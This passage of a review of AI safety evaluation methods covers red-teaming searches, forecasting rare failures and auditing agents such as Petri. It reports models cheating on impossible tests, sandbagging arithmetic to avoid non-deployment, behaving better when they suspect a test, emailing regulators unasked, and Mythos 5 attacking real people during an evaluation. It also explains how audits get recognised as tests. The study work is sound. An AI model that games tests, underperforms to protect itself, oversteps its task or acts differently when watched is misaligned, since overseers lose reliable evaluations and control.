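| Unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each principle has its own reward model. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that the judge behind the training data would call the higher-scoring one worse. CRL's smallest gain over random sampling, 3.4, corresponds to odds of roughly 30 to 1. Both algorithms also beat random sampling for all four principles that Rahn and colleagues tested on three other models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 Mini). CRL usually ended with slightly higher scores, but QCI got good results with fewer requests.

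These gains are less informative about ordinary users than they seem. They are differences in score, not in how often the model violates a principle, and the algorithms optimize against the same reward model that produces the scores. More importantly, Rahn and colleagues turned the filter off for these comparisons. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the principle against abuse, CRL's best category consisted of requests telling the model to be hostile and profane. A model that complies with such a request has arguably broken the principle, but it has done what the user asked.

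The evidence about innocent requests comes from individual categories that the search found with the filter on, across seven models, including three Claude models that are not in the numerical comparisons. Llama often predicted that AI would rule or eliminate humanity when asked for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Sonnet 4 produced sexist stereotypes when asked for funny names for women's courses, and GPT-4.1 Mini recommended contraband when asked about prison survival items. A request's language and format can matter as well as its subject. Rahn and colleagues report that timeline requests are far more likely to lead to talk of AI supremacy when they are in Chinese and ask for a list.

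Not every category is clearly a problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about its childhood in China when asked in Chinese for a casual essay on the Spring Festival. This violates the principle that an assistant should not claim a life history, but a user asking for such an essay may well want a first-person narrator.

### Narrow categories and broad ones

The size of the category also involves a tradeoff between strength and naturalness. CRL tends to keep adding attributes as the score rises, sometimes more than ten, and the requests become more alike. When Rahn and colleagues randomly removed attributes from one category for Claude Opus 4.1, the average score fell steadily as they removed more.

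Suppose a category defined by five attributes makes up one in a million requests, and 60% of the requests in it cause a failure. Dropping one attribute makes the category ten times as common but lowers the failure rate to 15%. Among a billion requests, the narrow category accounts for 600 failures and the broad one for 1,500. The broad category always accounts for at least as many failures because it contains the narrow one, but the narrow one has the higher average score.

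A narrow category is more useful for reproducing a failure and studying its cause, but a developer deciding what to fix first needs the total. The developer has to estimate the category's share of traffic separately, because the category's score doesn't include it.

### A catalogue of odd behaviour

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) applied automated searches on a much larger scale. The catalogue, which Transluce published in July 2026, has more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. The patterns range from fairly harmless ones, such as inventing a name for the user or answering an English question in Russian, to encouraging self-harm. Every case begins with a single user message.

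One of their two search methods uses the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour. The other writes and tests many prompts, and needs only the model's responses. They then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many more responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some behaviours appear in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them.

Repeated sampling matters at the low end of this range, where even 100 responses can easily miss a behaviour. But these rates are for prompts that the search selected, not for all traffic. If one request in a million fits a pattern and 1% of the responses to those requests are bad, a billion requests would produce about ten bad responses.

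The searches also found mistakes in the judge. An early version of its instructions for recognizing self-harm advice counted putting ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited this. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts the search had found, then revised the instructions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. This is a good safeguard because it checks the judge on the cases an optimizer is likely to exploit. But the judge is Gemma 4 31B, which is also one of the six models in the catalogue, and it may be more lenient towards responses like its own.

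### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A developer may test a thousand requests before release and receive a billion afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a behaviour will occur at the larger scale, even if it never appears in the test. They measure each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour. A request that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

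Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one in $n$ requests reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ requests. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that, among the highest values, this score rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample tend to behave. It is equivalent to $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinking by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

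Suppose the fitted line gives one in a million for $n = 100$ and one in 10,000 for $n = 1{,}000$. As powers of ten, these are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a third. The forecast continues the pattern:

| Requests | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

In the main experiment, a version of Claude wrote requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the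 scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. For a safety test, that difference may matter more than the average error, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

Many low-risk requests can together pose more risk than the worst single request. A million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure will probably produce at least one. Jones and colleagues also used tests of 1,000 requests to forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

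The researchers also tried the method on less adversarial inputs. Claude wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers measured how often each led a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to these questions may differ from what it would do in a real task.

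The largest extrapolation in these experiments was a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set. Going from a thousand requests to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. The line is fitted to only ten points, and any error in its slope adds more error to the forecast with each further tenfold increase. A rare kind of request that is missing from the test also has no effect on the fitted line.

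In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) steer sampling towards severe cases in stages instead of extrapolating, and track the probability of passing each stage. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of prompts sampled from that group pass a second, and 20% of the next group reach the target, the overall probability is 0.2%. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long responses, with as few as 200 evaluations. But they generate prompts by converting random points to the nearest tokens, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Even a precise probability is of limited use to a developer if the sampled prompts don't resemble the requests users send.

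### Attackers, new uses and missing requests

People who deliberately misuse a model don't draw their requests from the usual distribution. An attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion request can send it a thousand times. Abstractive red-teaming with the filter on is designed to ignore such rare requests, and the simulated attackers in the forecasting experiments don't change their approach when an attempt fails. Ordinary use and misuse are also hard to separate in the training data. Li and colleagues note that WildChat, one of the datasets they used, may contain attacks that real users wrote.

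Ordinary use also changes over time. Jones and colleagues assume the test requests come from the same distribution as later ones, but note that people may start using a model in new ways as its abilities improve. If a new product increases a category from one in a million requests to one in 10,000, failures in that category become 100 times as common even though the model hasn't changed. Repeating the forecast on recent traffic after release would help, but only once the change had begun.

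The hardest failures to find depend on requests the query model never writes. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators on 1.4 million requests, and a random sample of that size would probably miss a kind of request that makes up one in ten million. They kept only the first message of each conversation, so the search can't find failures that develop over several turns, which auditing agents look for. They also removed exact duplicates, so a short message sent by thousands of people counts once. Deduplication makes sense for training a varied generator, but it distorts the frequencies a developer would need to predict failures.

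CRL can't fix such gaps, because it changes only the descriptions and relies on the same query generator to turn them into requests. Given a description of something unfamiliar, the generator may write an unconvincing imitation or drift back to a more common kind of request. A developer with access to real conversations can get the missing probability by counting how many fit a category that the search has found. For kinds of request that the search never tried, the developer has to start from the conversations.

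## Realism of test scenarios built by auditing agents

Searches for a single request can't find failures that depend on a whole situation. For example, a coding assistant can't tamper with a project's tests unless it has a project, tools for editing files and a user who wants the tests to pass. An *auditing agent* is a language model that invents such a situation and plays every part except that of the model under test, called the target. Naturalness then means how closely the situation resembles real use. A capable target may notice that a situation is artificial and behave differently as a result. A neuron doesn't respond differently because someone is studying it, although an image of static may still give a misleading idea of what it does.

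### How an audit works

Petri, an open-source auditing agent that Anthropic released in 2025, is in wide use, and AI companies report its findings when they release models. An audit goes roughly like this, according to Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation and the behaviour to look for.
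2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and defines its tools.
3. The auditor writes the user's messages. When the target uses a tool, say to open a file, the auditor makes up the result.
4. If one approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.
5. A separate judge model scores the transcript for bad behaviour.

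One seed from Kissane and colleagues specifies a project with a real bug in the code that formats HTML tables and a test that no fix can satisfy. The user asks the target to fix the code without changing the tests. If the target honestly asks about the impossible test, the auditor tries other phrasings to see whether any leads the target to cheat.

Like other searches for bad behaviour, Petri doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs. Bloom, a related tool, generates many scenarios around one behaviour and plays each out without rollbacks (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). It reports the share of conversations in which the behaviour scores at least 7 out of 10. This measurement is more consistent, but it still doesn't predict how often the behaviour will occur in deployment, because a model wrote the scenarios to elicit it. The results also depend on the auditor. In a test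 with a model instructed to grow steadily peppier, the measured difference from the ordinary model was only about 1 point with GPT-5 as auditor, compared with about 6 with other auditors.

### Comparing an audit with a real transcript

To measure realism, Kissane and colleagues show a judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. They repeat this with many real transcripts. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. If audits were indistinguishable from the real transcripts, the win rate would average 50%.

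A simpler measure is how often the target says it suspects a test, but a model can suspect one without saying so. Another is a judge's rating of each transcript by itself, but when Kissane's team tried this, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. A comparison at least forces the judge to choose which of two transcripts looks more like a test.

The main experiment used five seeds with impossible tests and ran ten audits of each. In one condition the auditor had to invent everything, and in another it could browse a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and copy or adapt them. Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. Each audit was compared with 25 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, giving 1,250 pairs per condition. The audits' average win rate was 4.6% without the library and 32.8% with it.

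The judge's reasoning gives some idea of why. With the real materials, the judge was much less likely to call an audit "too clean". It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of.

The extra realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. This is weak evidence that realism doesn't matter. The improved audits still lost two-thirds of their comparisons, so the target may have been able to recognize both versions as tests. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in.

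The win rates also depend on the choice of real sessions and judge. All 25 real sessions came from one researcher's work and were lower-stakes than a typical audit, so the judge could often spot the test by picking the more dramatic transcript. Judges also varied greatly in how well they detected audits. The improvement may not extend beyond coding. When the team tried a similar approach in chats that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), giving the auditor examples of real users' messages made little difference.

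### Real conversations that look like tests

In a higher-stakes scenario, the target is working through small coding tasks when it receives an alert that a newer model will replace it. The target can edit the script that will shut it down. Kissane and colleagues compared these audits with a more varied set of 30 real transcripts: ten coding sessions, ten chats involving misuse or harmful requests, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. Even with the library of real materials, the win rate was near 0%. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

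They then had the judge compare the 30 real transcripts with one another. The harmful chats won least often, although they were just as real as the others, and the coding sessions won most often. The pattern was weaker with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so it is partly specific to Sonnet 4.5.

But some suspicion of severe situations is justified. Let $s$ be the situation and $d$ the details of how it plays out. By Bayes' rule,

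$$\ln\frac{P(\text{test}\mid s,d)}{P(\text{real}\mid s,d)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})} + \ln\frac{P(s\mid \text{test})}{P(s\mid \text{real})} + \ln\frac{P(d\mid s,\text{test})}{P(d\mid s,\text{real})}.$$

Real codebases and tools can make the details of a test less revealing, but they don't change how much more common its scenario is in tests than in real conversations. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's conversations is a test, and that a threatened shutdown comes up in one in 100 tests but only one in a million real conversations. Even if every detail is perfect, the odds are about ten to one that a conversation with a threatened shutdown is a test. For a routine bug fix that is equally common in both, the odds are 999 to one that the conversation is real.

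The severity of a scenario can therefore limit its realism, however good the simulation, so a severe scenario is better judged against real transcripts of the same kind than against a 50% win rate. If real harmful chats won only 20% of their comparisons, an audit of similar severity that won 19.3% would be about as realistic as it could get. For a threatened shutdown, however, there may be hardly any real transcripts to compare.

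Even when a test scenario depicts an ordinary situation, its details can reveal that it is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri recreate 50 real Claude Code sessions from their first user messages, so that each audit had the same task as the original. Each of the four target models also served as the judge of its own audits. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the best single method of improving realism still had a win rate below 20%.

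### What more realistic audits find

In one of those methods, *critique refinement*, a copy of the target criticizes drafts of each action the auditor will take and picks the one that looks most like real use. The table gives realism win rates on 149 seeds.

| Target and judge | Ordinary Petri | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
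| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 32.8%, or with one another, because each row has a different judge. The same model also picks the drafts and judges the result, so part of the gain may reflect that model's particular standard of realism. However, most targets also voiced suspicion less often, which is some evidence that the improvement is real.

The refined audits tended to drift from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahlqvist and colleagues also spent a similar amount of computation on more attempts at eliciting bad behaviour. The most concerning of these attempts was worse than the refined audit but much less realistic. The searches for images and prompts showed the same tradeoff between strength and naturalness.

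Realism also changed which behaviours appeared. The refined audits were less blunt and built up more gradually. GPT-5.5 behaved better in them, because its worst actions had mostly been drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator when it had evidence of wrongdoing and no person to turn to. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse, because it refused in ordinary audits when the harmful aim was stated openly but often went along with harm that was part of routine work. An unrealistic audit can therefore make one model look more dangerous than it is and another look safer.

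An auditing agent can also continue a real session instead of inventing one. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut public coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges. The continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the originals and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. The 900 audits contained no explicit statements from the targets that they were in a test, and only five transcripts contained possible signs of suspicion.

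Comparing each audit with its own source session also avoids treating 50% as the goal. But the comparison used only ten sessions, and the judge saw the real beginning along with the invented ending, which probably made the audits harder to detect. Like the replayed ChatGPT conversations of Williams and colleagues, the method can't easily cover situations very different from those in the collection.

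### What models do when they recognize a test

Recent models often suggest that they may be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The institute also found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had written in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

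A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting differently. Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour by examining the model's internal activations. In 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures come from Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

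A direct way to measure the effect is to tell the model it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task with an easy way to cheat, to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

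Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling agents only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling them what the evaluation was for had a large effect. A false description of the purpose shifted results in the opposite direction from a true one. These findings may be compatible with the Fable experiment, because a line about measuring behaviour, placed in a task with an obvious way to cheat, comes close to stating the purpose of the test.

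Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the evaluation was testing. So recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The talk reports that the model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This is evidence that suspecting a test makes the model behave better, but a feature for suspicious content may also help a model recognize a harmful request, so suppressing it could have made behaviour worse for that reason too.

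Contrived scenarios can also produce bad behaviour that has nothing to do with recognizing a test. Gerson and Aditya examined one in which a model reads that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50% on arithmetic questions. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score, although the result looks like deliberate underperformance to protect itself. When Gerson and Aditya made the user's wishes clearer, the rate fell to 4.2%. They add that current models rarely show such behaviours consistently without some contrivance, so removing every artificial element may leave little to study.

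Models can also mistake reality for a simulation. During a security evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.
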